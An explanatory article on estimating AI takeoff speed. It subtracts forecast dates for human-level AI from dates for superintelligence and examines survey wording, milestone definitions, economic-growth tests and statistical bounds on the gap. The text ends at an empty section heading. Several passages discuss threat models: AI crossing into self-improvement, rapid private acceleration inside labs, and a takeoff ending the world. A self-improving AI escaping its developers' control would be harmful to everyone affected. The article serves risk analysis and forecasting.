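# Inferring takeoff speed from separate forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI

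## What an implied takeoff speed is

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. A short transition is a fast takeoff and a long one is a slow takeoff. Many forecasters give one date for human-level AI and another for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually everything, without addressing the transition itself. An implied takeoff speed is the gap readers get by subtracting the first date from the second.

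Suppose a forecaster's median date is 2030 for human-level AI and 2035 for superintelligence. These two dates alone don't determine how long she expects takeoff to last. She might expect it to take five years, but she could also consistently think that superintelligence will probably arrive within a year of human-level AI.

### Dates, gaps and probabilities

Some notation helps. H is the date at which AI first meets a stated human-level milestone. S is the date at which AI first meets a stated superhuman milestone. The gap, G, is the time between them:

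G = S − H

If every AI that meets the superhuman milestone also meets the human-level one, S can't come before H, so G is zero or more.

Nobody knows H or S, so a forecast of either one spreads probability over many possible dates. A forecaster can express this as a cumulative probability, the chance that AI has met the milestone by a given date. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between them. Other percentiles work the same way. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who worked on AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, forecast when coding at an AI company would be fully automated. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085.

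Forecasts like Lifland's are lopsided because a milestone can slip by many decades but cannot arrive before today. The long tail of late dates pulls the mean well past the median. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected 170 responses from AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013. Each respondent gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

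Published forecasts use "median" in two slightly different senses. Lifland's mid-2032 is the median of one person's probability distribution, while the 2040 figure is the median of answers from a group of people who each gave their own median.

Some respondents also ticked "never", including 28 at the 90% level, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. The gap G is infinite if human-level AI arrives but superintelligence never does, and undefined if human-level AI never arrives. Any probability for G is therefore conditional on AI reaching the human-level milestone at some point.

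A marginal forecast is a probability distribution for one date alone. Most readers who subtract one date from the other are working from two marginal forecasts, one for H and one for S. A joint forecast gives a probability to each *pair* of dates, so it also includes how the forecaster thinks the two dates are related. The table below shows two invented joint forecasts, each consisting of five equally likely futures (20% each).

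| Future | H (both forecasts) | S in forecast A | G in forecast A | S in forecast B | G in forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year | 2029 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years | 2045 | 16 years |
| 3 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years | 2031 | 1 year |
| 4 | 2034 | 2041 | 7 years | 2035 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years | 2041 | 1 year |

Forecasts A and B contain the same human-level dates and the same superhuman dates, though B has the superhuman dates in a different order. Both therefore have a median of 2030 for H and 2035 for S. But the median gap is five years in A and one year in B, and the chance of a gap of two years or less is 40% in A and 80% in B. No future in B has a gap close to five years. Someone who holds forecast B thinks superintelligence will follow quickly unless some obstacle delays it, in which case it will take a very long time.

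The two forecasts match at every percentile for each date, so asking the forecasters for more detail about either date would not distinguish them. They differ in the dependence between H and S, meaning how much learning one date changes the probabilities of the other. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, forecaster A expects superintelligence in 2031 and forecaster B expects it in 2045.

The chance that the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is at most g years is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs of arrival dates that are at most g years apart.

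P(G ≤ g) = sum of P(H = h and S = s) over all pairs with s − h ≤ g

Each term in that sum is the probability of one pair of values for H and S. A marginal forecast gives only totals, such as the probability that H is 2029 whatever S is, and many different sets of pair probabilities add up to the same totals.

### Where the idea comes from, and why the length matters

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the usual source for measuring takeoff speed as a length of time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, Bostrom asks how long it will take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Most later forecasts define takeoff speed as the length of the period between roughly human-level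 AI and superintelligence. *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, attributes this definition to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who also wrote about speeds of takeoff in 2014.

Bostrom used a ratio to judge which of his bands was likely: the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention, and later because the system would pass "crossover", the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide lays out this argument in ten steps and expresses doubt that it holds. It identifies the most controversial step as the assumption that quick progress before crossover must either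 become explosive by itself or bring crossover close.

People care about G because it is the time left to notice, study and respond after AI has matched human ability. If the gap lasts a few days, only preparations made beforehand can help much. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, applies this to the control problem, which is how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers. A fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve that problem if no one had already solved it. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says that a gradual takeoff may leave people room to intervene if the first systems have design flaws, but that a rapid takeoff would be preferable if the systems were correctly designed. The case for wanting a long gap therefore depends on expecting design mistakes, which seems reasonable.

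G is an imperfect measure of warning time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers both how fast capabilities will improve and whether anyone will notice in time to respond. On the rapid view it describes, much of the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before the products reach the economy. Governments would then learn of human-level AI some time after H and have less than G left. On the gradual view, weaker systems will already have changed the world before H, so the warning starts earlier.

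People who agree about the first date may also disagree about the length of the gap. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are unworried about extinction from AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI) within a few years, as the worried do, but doubt that AI will transform the physical world soon afterwards. A country with a six-month lead in AI could dominate all the others if AI let it do centuries' worth of weapons research in that time, but probably could not if research continued at its usual pace. Cotra also warns that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, and the choice of milestones can change G a good deal.

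Sources also define the adjectives differently. An eighteen-month gap would be "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme and "soft" in *Brief Notes*, which reserves "hard" for minutes, hours or days. It would be "fast" in the Metaculus essay, which sets the limit at two years but calls that somewhat arbitrary. Two years is a convenient limit because many human institutions need about that long to act. Below, "fast takeoff" means a gap of two years or less unless a source sets another limit.

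### Three routes to the gap

**Subtracting date forecasts** is the easiest way to get a figure for G, since date forecasts are plentiful. It requires two marginal forecasts for compatible milestones, preferably from the same people at the same time, and an assumption about the dependence between H and S, which readers tend to make without noticing. Subtracting the medians gives the right answer if, for instance, the forecaster believes the gap will be the same length whenever human-level AI arrives, but few forecasters state such a belief. Different methods can give very different results. The Metaculus essay treated 15 years between two median dates as soft evidence for a slower takeoff, while forecasters on the same site who answered questions about the gap itself gave medians of about a year or less.

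**Asking for the gap directly** avoids that assumption, because the respondents do the combining in their heads. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of that point. Forecasters can also give a whole distribution for G. One snapshot of Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) has a lower quartile of about 8 months, a median of about 30 and an upper quartile of 120. This method needs a clearly stated start and end, and people with a considered view about the time in between. The considered view may be the scarcest of these, since someone can have thought hard about when human-level AI will come and hardly at all about the years after it.

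A direct answer usually doesn't show how the gap varies with the starting date. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to average over every year in which HLMI might arrive, whether 2030 or 2090. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and forecasts the time from then to wildly superhuman abilities. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This forecast is more definite, but it applies only to a start in March 2027. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2035, when there might be far more computing power to run it on, the gap could be quite different.

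**Modelling both dates together** produces pairs of dates directly. The modeller writes equations for how AI progress depends on inputs such as computing power, research staff and the share of research that AI can do. A computer draws one value for each uncertain input, runs the equations forward and records when the simulated AI passes each milestone. Subtracting one date from the other gives the value of G for that run. Repeating this many times produces a much longer version of the table above, with one row per run. AI Futures Project does this for a series of milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Tom Davidson used the same technique in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. But his takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, so it ends at about the point where Bostrom's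 begins.

Building a model takes far more input than the other two routes: a mechanism, a range for every uncertain quantity in it, and a view on which of those quantities tend to be high or low together. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It also assumed that simulated AIs that improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments. Some of the dependence between early arrival and fast takeoff in its results therefore comes from this assumption.

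In practice forecasters mix the routes. Lifland started from the model's output and adjusted it by judgment. He moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, and he separately raised from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence follows within three years. The simulation had produced pairs, each with a starting date and a gap. His changes may well be improvements, but they give only a separate forecast for each quantity, so a reader who wanted to derive the date of superintelligence would again have to assume how the two are related.

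## How the choice of milestones changes the gap

The gap G gets shorter when a forecaster raises the human-level threshold and longer when they raise the superhuman threshold, even if nobody has changed their mind about how AI will develop.

Suppose a forecaster is certain of these four dates:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI does most office jobs as well as a typical worker | 2029 |
| AI matches the best experts at all office work | 2032 |
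| AI far exceeds the best experts at all office work | 2034 |
| AI does every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2037 |

Many people would use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best experts, and "human-level AI" could mean any of the other three milestones. If human-level means matching a typical office worker, this forecaster's takeoff lasts five years. If it means matching the best experts, takeoff lasts two years and counts as fast. If it means doing every job, superintelligence arrives three years before human-level AI, so the gap is negative.

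Published forecasts also change with the choice of milestones. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 50% chance of a takeoff lasting under three years when he counted cognitive tasks across the world economy, but about 30% when he counted only tasks in AI research and development (R&D). He expects AI to automate its own R&D before the rest of the economy, so progress would already have sped up by the time the economy-wide takeoff begins.

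Differences in milestones also make forecasters harder to compare. Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. That makes their takeoff look longer, because they measure it from an earlier milestone.

### Two milestones that should nearly coincide

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey in which neither milestone is far beyond human ability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They used two wordings to ask when AI would outperform people at everything.

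One question was about HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which requires every occupation to be fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both questions came with instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

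The combined forecasts were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, based on 774 answers. To get these dates, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The "median" of 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

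The two earlier surveys in the series had the same pattern:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Difference at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Machines that were slightly better and slightly cheaper than people at everything would meet the definitions of both HLMI and full automation. A reader who took HLMI for human-level AI and full automation for something well beyond it might mistake the gap between the two forecasts for an extremely slow takeoff.

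The dates are also in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If so, full automation can't come later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year must be at least as high. In the survey answers, however, full automation comes later at both the 10% and 50% probability levels, so no joint forecast can match both sets of answers and respect this logic. Grace and colleagues say that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. But if machines needed decades to get from doing every task to doing whole jobs, the 69 years would measure that transition, not the time from human-level to superhuman AI.

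Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences of opinion between the two groups are an unlikely explanation. The cause is probably in the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know what it is, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Some people may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or have dated the adoption of AI despite the instructions.

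Naming a hard occupation just before answering seems a plausible reason for the later forecasts, since it reminds people that one job that is hard to automate is enough to delay the milestone. One such task would delay HLMI just as much, but the HLMI question didn't prompt people to think of one.

The year 2116 is also partly an extrapolation. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, 50 at most. For them, the probability 93 years ahead depends heavily on the type of curve Grace and colleagues fitted. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

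The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the milestone stays the same. Respondents who gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years produced a 50% date 34 years ahead, while those who gave the year for fixed probabilities produced one 17 years ahead. Taking H from one format and S from the other could therefore lengthen or shorten the gap by well over a decade.

Surveys can also use the same name for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom's "HLMI" only had to match a typical person in most professions, while the 2023 survey's had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 result using Müller and Bostrom's much easier definition. Under that definition, some of the 69-year gap would look like real progress from doing most jobs to doing all of them.

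### Definitions in current forecasts

Newer forecasts define their milestones in more detail, which makes the differences between them easier to find. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The table compares the paper's definition of AGI with four of the milestones in AI Futures Project's model.

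| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | Every mainly non-physical occupation, and at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 levels of performance | Commercially available; costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour; more than half of panellists agree that it exists |
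| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Coding at a company trying to build AGI | As productive alone as the company's human coders without AI | Uses at most 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | All AI software R&D | Judges research as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers equal to the best one | Works within a present-day AI company |
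| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | At least as good as top human experts | Has a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | Twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional | Has a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

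LEAP's AGI and AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI could arrive years apart, even though they look similar. LEAP's standard is the 90th percentile, which is lower than the top experts and tends to make its date earlier. Its other conditions tend to make the date later, because they exclude a system that an AI company keeps for its own use or one that costs ten times as much as a human worker. AI Futures Project is much more lenient about cost, and allows its top-expert-dominating AI to use up to half of the country's AI computing power to do a tenth of the jobs.

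LEAP's question is about when most of its panellists will accept that AGI exists, which could be well after a qualifying system goes on sale. This adds a further delay of unknown length. The standard is also somewhat ambiguous. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, while the main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile.

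So a reader can't subtract LEAP's AGI date (a median of 2050 among experts, if it comes this century) from a forecast of superintelligence as AI Futures Project defines it. If a company built top-expert-dominating AI in 2031, used it privately to build superintelligence in 2032, and released an affordable product in 2033, LEAP's AGI would arrive in 2033 at the earliest, at least a year after superintelligence. Yet superintelligence would have come one year after top-expert-dominating AI, which is a fast takeoff by any ordinary standard.

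The starting point also matters within AI Futures Project's list of milestones. Lifland gives a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, which may still be worse than people at choosing research directions and at most other work. If AI passes the milestones in the order of the table, top-expert-dominating AI, which matches top experts across the board, comes later. His chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone would then be at least 60%, and probably higher.

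### Measuring effects instead of abilities

Another approach is to measure AI's effect on the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of goods and services produced, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. Under this definition, takeoff speed depends on whether the world has several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes explosive.

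This test needs no definition of human-level AI or superintelligence. Statisticians already measure output, so people with different ideas about intelligence could agree on the result. The test also reflects a disagreement that G can miss, about how much weaker AI will change the world *before* anyone builds a very powerful system.

But dangerous changes may not show up in world output. In a debate about the proposal (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, predicted that output would stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. He argued that regulation and other obstacles keep new abilities from reaching the economy. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely speed up vaccination. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as a doubling of output, which would make his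 scenario a fast takeoff. But if everyone died and nothing of economic value followed, neither kind of doubling would occur and the test would have no result.

The test can also classify gradual technical progress as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but has little effect on the economy until it is almost transformative. Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, which is almost a doubling. Modest growth in human output would make up the difference,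 so this takeoff only just counts as slow.

If AI output instead quadrupled every year, total output would first double within a year when AI output rose from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. The total would have grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast, even though AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

Many plausible futures may be this close to the line. In his reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it in futures near the line. He also thought it fairly likely that some ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on the value assigned to AI R&D relative to other intellectual work. Forecasters who use this test have to agree on how to measure output, which may be as hard as agreeing on a definition of AGI.

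In 2026, Cotra proposed a different measure, the number of years of progress in physical technology that the world makes per calendar year. One "year of progress" is the average annual progress over roughly the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks readers how fast these fields would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists in 2028.

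On the fast view Cotra describes, AI improves itself until it is vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology changes little. It then takes months or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She also describes a view on which there is no takeoff, and automated science might go modestly faster or just keep up the old pace.

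Cotra's measure can express that last view, which G captures poorly. Someone who thinks AI will automate science without transforming it may expect superintelligence never to arrive, but can still answer "about one year per year". The measure is also more specific than "superintelligence" about what AI would be able to do, and it gives a rate for every year, while Christiano's test gives a single result.

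The unit is hard to define, though, because batteries might make ten years of progress in one year while spacecraft make two, and there is no obvious way to average them. Physical technology also lags behind AI. On Cotra's fast view, it barely advances during the months when AI becomes vastly superhuman, which is when developers would most need to know that a takeoff had begun. Converting this measure into a length of time again requires choosing a threshold, since the time from automated science to ten years of progress per year could be much shorter than the time to a hundred.

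### Tests for a usable pair

Measures of AI's effects are useful alongside G, but most published forecasts give dates for when AI will reach certain abilities. Before subtracting one date from another, a reader can check three things about how the milestones are defined.

Both milestones should cover the same kind of task. If the human-level milestone includes physical labour and the superhuman one covers only cognitive work, the gap reflects progress in robotics as well as takeoff speed. Robots may take longer to match people than software does, so the superhuman date may even come first. Starting from a narrow skill such as coding makes the gap too long, because it then includes the time AI needs to become good at everything else.

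The two milestones should also have the same cost and deployment conditions. If one forecaster dates the first system that works in a laboratory and another dates the first that is cheap and on sale, the gap between their dates includes the time it takes to cut costs and release a product. Forecasts of feasibility, adoption and expert agreement are about different events, even if the ability is the same.

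Finally, meeting the superhuman milestone should logically require meeting the human-level one, which rules out a negative gap. Published forecasts can be checked against this requirement, because the probability of reaching the human-level milestone by any given year must be at least as high as that of reaching the superhuman one. A superintelligence that is too expensive or not on sale would fail LEAP's definition of AGI, even though "superintelligence" sounds as though it must include "AGI".

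The table applies these checks to some of the pairs above.

| Earlier milestone → later milestone | Same kind of task? | Same conditions? | Does the later one include the earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI → full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Yes, on a natural reading | Nearly; only the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science | No, the inclusion runs the other way |
| AGI (LEAP) → superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Nearly | No | No |
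| Automated coder → superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | No | No | Probably, but the definitions don't guarantee it |
| Top-expert-dominating AI → superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI → AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | Yes | Yes, neither has a cost limit | Yes |

The last two pairs pass, but their gaps aren't comparable. Müller and Bostrom start from a typical person, so their gap includes the time it takes AI to get from typical to expert ability, while AI Futures Project's gap starts at the top experts. The end point is also partly arbitrary. If AI Futures Project required superintelligence to be three times as far above the best people, instead of twice, the same simulated futures would have longer gaps.

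## What two separate date forecasts reveal about the gap

Forecasts A and B, the invented pair in the first section, had the same distribution of dates for each milestone but different median gaps and different chances of a fast takeoff. Two marginal forecasts for compatible milestones still determine the mean gap. They also set lower and upper limits on the chance of a fast takeoff, though these limits can be very far apart.

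A forecaster might think that human-level AI will arrive in 2028, 2030, 2034 or 2045, and superhuman AI in 2030, 2034, 2045 or 2060, each with probability 1/4, but not say which dates go together. They might go together in order, with the earliest human-level date matched to the earliest superhuman date, and so on. Or equal dates might go together wherever possible, which leaves 2028 with 2060.

| H | S, paired in order | Gap (years) | S, equal dates paired | Gap (years) |
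|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2 | 2060 | 32 |
| 2030 | 2034 | 4 | 2030 | 0 |
| 2034 | 2045 | 11 | 2034 | 0 |
| 2045 | 2060 | 15 | 2045 | 0 |
| **Mean: 2034.25** | **2042.25** | **8** | **2042.25** | **8** |

The equal-date forecast is odd because someone who holds it expects AI to go from human-level to superhuman immediately, unless human-level AI arrives in 2028, in which case she expects the transition to take 32 years. But the forecast is consistent with everything she published, and ruling it out requires a further belief about how AI develops.

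### Why subtraction works for the mean

The mean gap is eight years in both cases, and it would be eight years for any other pairing. To see why, write the mean of G as a sum over all pairs of dates:

Mean of G = sum of (s − h) × P(H = h and S = s)

= sum of s × P(H = h and S = s) − sum of h × P(H = h and S = s)

For any one superhuman date s, adding up P(H = h and S = s) over every h gives P(S = s), which comes straight from the marginal forecast for S. The sum containing s is therefore just the mean of S. By the same reasoning the sum containing h is the mean of H, so

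mean of G = mean of S − mean of H.

The pair probabilities have dropped out. For continuous dates, the same argument works with integrals in place of sums.

Both means have to be finite. If the forecaster gives even a 1% chance that superhuman AI never arrives, her mean date for it is infinite. She can leave out the futures where it never arrives, but she has to leave them out of both forecasts. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that human-level AI comes in 2030 and superhuman AI in 2032, and a 50% chance that human-level AI comes in 2050 and superhuman AI never does. The mean date for human-level AI over all futures is 2040, and the mean date for superhuman AI over the futures where it arrives is 2032. Subtracting the first from the second gives minus eight years, although superhuman AI comes two years after human-level AI in the only future where both arrive.

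Most published forecasts also give percentiles instead of means, so a reader has to guess the shape of the tail. In a forecast like Lifland's, the last tenth of the probability starts in 2085. If the average date in that tenth were 2200 instead of 2100, the mean would be ten years later, but the published percentiles would be the same.

Even a reliable estimate of the mean gap is little help in judging whether takeoff will be fast. If S never comes before H, the chance of a gap longer than k years is at most the mean gap divided by k. With a mean of eight years, the chance of a gap over 16 years is at most 50%. For a gap over two years, the limit is 400%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. A mean can also be misleading. *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment* (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022) describes a hypothetical medical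 treatment whose average effect is positive although only 49.75% of patients benefit, because a few very large effects pull the average up. Similarly, a small chance of a very long gap can make the mean gap in a takeoff forecast long even if the gap will probably be short.

### Why it fails for the median and the chance of a fast takeoff

If the dates are paired in order, one gap in four is two years or less, so the chance of a fast takeoff is 25%. If equal dates are paired with each other, the chance is 75%. The median gap, taken as halfway between the two middle values, is 7.5 years with the first pairing and zero with the second.

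Any joint forecast with these marginals gives a fast takeoff a probability between 25% and 75%. No human-level date is earlier than 2028, so if superhuman AI arrives in 2030, the gap is at most two years. A fast takeoff therefore has a probability of at least 25%. No human-level date is later than 2045, so if superhuman AI arrives in 2060, the gap is at least 15 years. A slow takeoff therefore also has a probability of at least 25%, which limits a fast one to 75%. The two pairings in the table reach 25% and 75%, so these bounds are sharp, meaning they are the lowest and highest values possible given what is known.

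Every value in between is possible too. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the two pairings has the same marginals and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff.

The spread of the gap is just as uncertain. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean, is 5.2 years for the in-order pairing and 13.9 years for the equal-date one. Nutz and Wang (2021), in *The Directional Optimal Transport*, prove that pairings of these two kinds give the smallest and largest possible spread when S can't come before H. To construct the pairing with the largest spread, they start with the latest human-level date and work backwards, matching each human-level date with the earliest unused superhuman date that doesn't precede it. In this example, that produces the equal-date pairing.

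Subtracting the median dates to get the median gap relies on two conditions. Earlier human-level dates must be paired with earlier superhuman dates, and the difference between matching percentiles must never shrink from earlier percentiles to later ones. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (Kim, 2018) sets out both conditions for the equivalent problem in economics. The four-date example meets them when its dates are paired in order, since its gaps grow from 2 to 15 years. Its median dates are 2032 and 2039.5, and the difference of 7.5 years equals the median gap.

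Even if earlier human-level AI always means earlier superhuman AI, the difference between the median dates may not equal the median gap. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2040, and superhuman AI follows in 2040, 2041 or 2050, respectively. The median dates are six years apart, but the gaps are 10, 6 and 10 years, so the median gap is 10 years.

### The same problem in medicine

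The general results come from medical and economic statistics. A researcher may want to know how much a drug changes each patient's blood pressure. A trial shows the distribution of blood pressure among treated patients and the distribution among untreated ones, but it can't show both outcomes for the same patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

The outcome without treatment corresponds to H, the outcome with treatment to S, and the treatment's effect to G. In both problems, we have the two separate distributions but not the pairs. The average effect of a drug is easy to estimate for the same reason the mean gap is easy to calculate.

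Côté and Wang (2026), in *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments*, explain why the average effect may not be enough. Suppose four untreated patients have readings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four treated patients have readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The drug may raise everyone's reading by 1, or it may raise the reading of one patient in four by 4 and do nothing to the rest. If the reading is a side effect such as higher blood pressure, a doctor might accept a small rise in everyone but refuse to risk a large one. The doctor needs to know the chance that the effect exceeds some threshold, which has the same form as the chance that a takeoff lasts more than two years.

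The analogy is imperfect because a reader can ask a forecaster when she would expect superhuman AI if human-level AI arrived in a given year, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

### The Makarov bounds

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what the distributions of two quantities reveal about the distribution of their sum. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf answered him independently in papers published in 1982. Subtracting H is the same as adding −H, so their answer also covers differences. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, give a version that works for any pair of distributions. For the gap between two dates, it is:

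lowest P(G ≤ g) = the largest value, over all dates t, of P(S ≤ t) − P(H < t − g)

highest P(G ≤ g) = 1 + the smallest value, over all dates t, of P(S ≤ t) − P(H < t − g)

Here g is a gap length, such as two years, and t is any date the reader chooses. P(S ≤ t) is the chance that superhuman AI has arrived by t. P(H < t − g) is the chance that human-level AI arrived more than g years before t. For dates in the distant past, both chances are zero, so the lower bound is never negative and the upper bound never exceeds 1.

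Both formulas follow from the fact that two events with probabilities a and b both happen with probability at least a + b − 1. This is because the probability that at least one of them doesn't happen is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b).

For the lower bound, choose any date t. If superhuman AI arrives by t, and human-level AI arrives no earlier than t − g, then the gap can't be longer than g. So P(G ≤ g) is at least the chance that both of these things happen, and that is at least

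P(S ≤ t) + P(H ≥ t − g) − 1 = P(S ≤ t) − P(H < t − g).

This holds for every t, so the best lower bound comes from the t that makes the expression largest.

The two forecasts put an upper bound on the probability that the gap is g or less. If human-level AI arrives before t − g and superhuman AI arrives after t, the gap is longer than g. The probability of this is at least P(H < t − g) − P(S ≤ t), where H and S are the respective arrival dates. The probability of a gap of g or less is therefore at most 1 minus that difference.

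On a graph with H along the bottom and S up the side, each of these combinations is a rectangle with one corner on the line S = H + g. Marginal forecasts constrain the probability of a rectangle because it is defined by one condition on H and one on S. The futures with a gap of g or less fill the region below the slanted line, so even the best rectangle usually covers only part of them. Makarov and Rüschendorf proved that no argument from the marginal forecasts alone can do better.

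In the four-date example with g = 2, t = 2030 gives the best lower bound. The chance that S has arrived by then is 25%, and the chance that H came before 2028 is zero, so the lower bound is 25%. For the upper bound, one good choice is t = 2050. The chance that S has arrived by then is 75%, and H is certain to have come before 2048, so the upper bound is 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 75%. These match the bounds found above from the individual dates.

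A reader with two published curves can estimate by eye the lowest possible chances of a short gap and a long one. The reader plots the cumulative probability of each milestone, then slides the superhuman curve g years to the left. The most it then rises above the human-level curve at any point is the lowest possible chance of a gap of g years or less. The most it falls below that curve is the lowest possible chance of a longer gap.

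Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 20 years from the start of 2027, and superhuman AI at any time in the 20 years from the start of 2032. The two curves have the same shape and lie five years apart, so the mean gap is five years. But the chance of a fast takeoff, with a gap of two years or less, could be anything from zero to 85%. It is zero if the gap is always five years. The upper limit comes from sliding the superhuman curve two years earlier, which still leaves it three years behind the human-level curve. Three years out of 20 is 15% of the probability, so there must be at least a 15% chance of a gap longer than two years. The chance of a fast takeoff reaches 85% if human-level AI in the first three years leads to a gap of 22 years, while any later arrival leads to a gap of exactly two.

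### Whole years, exact limits and several gap lengths

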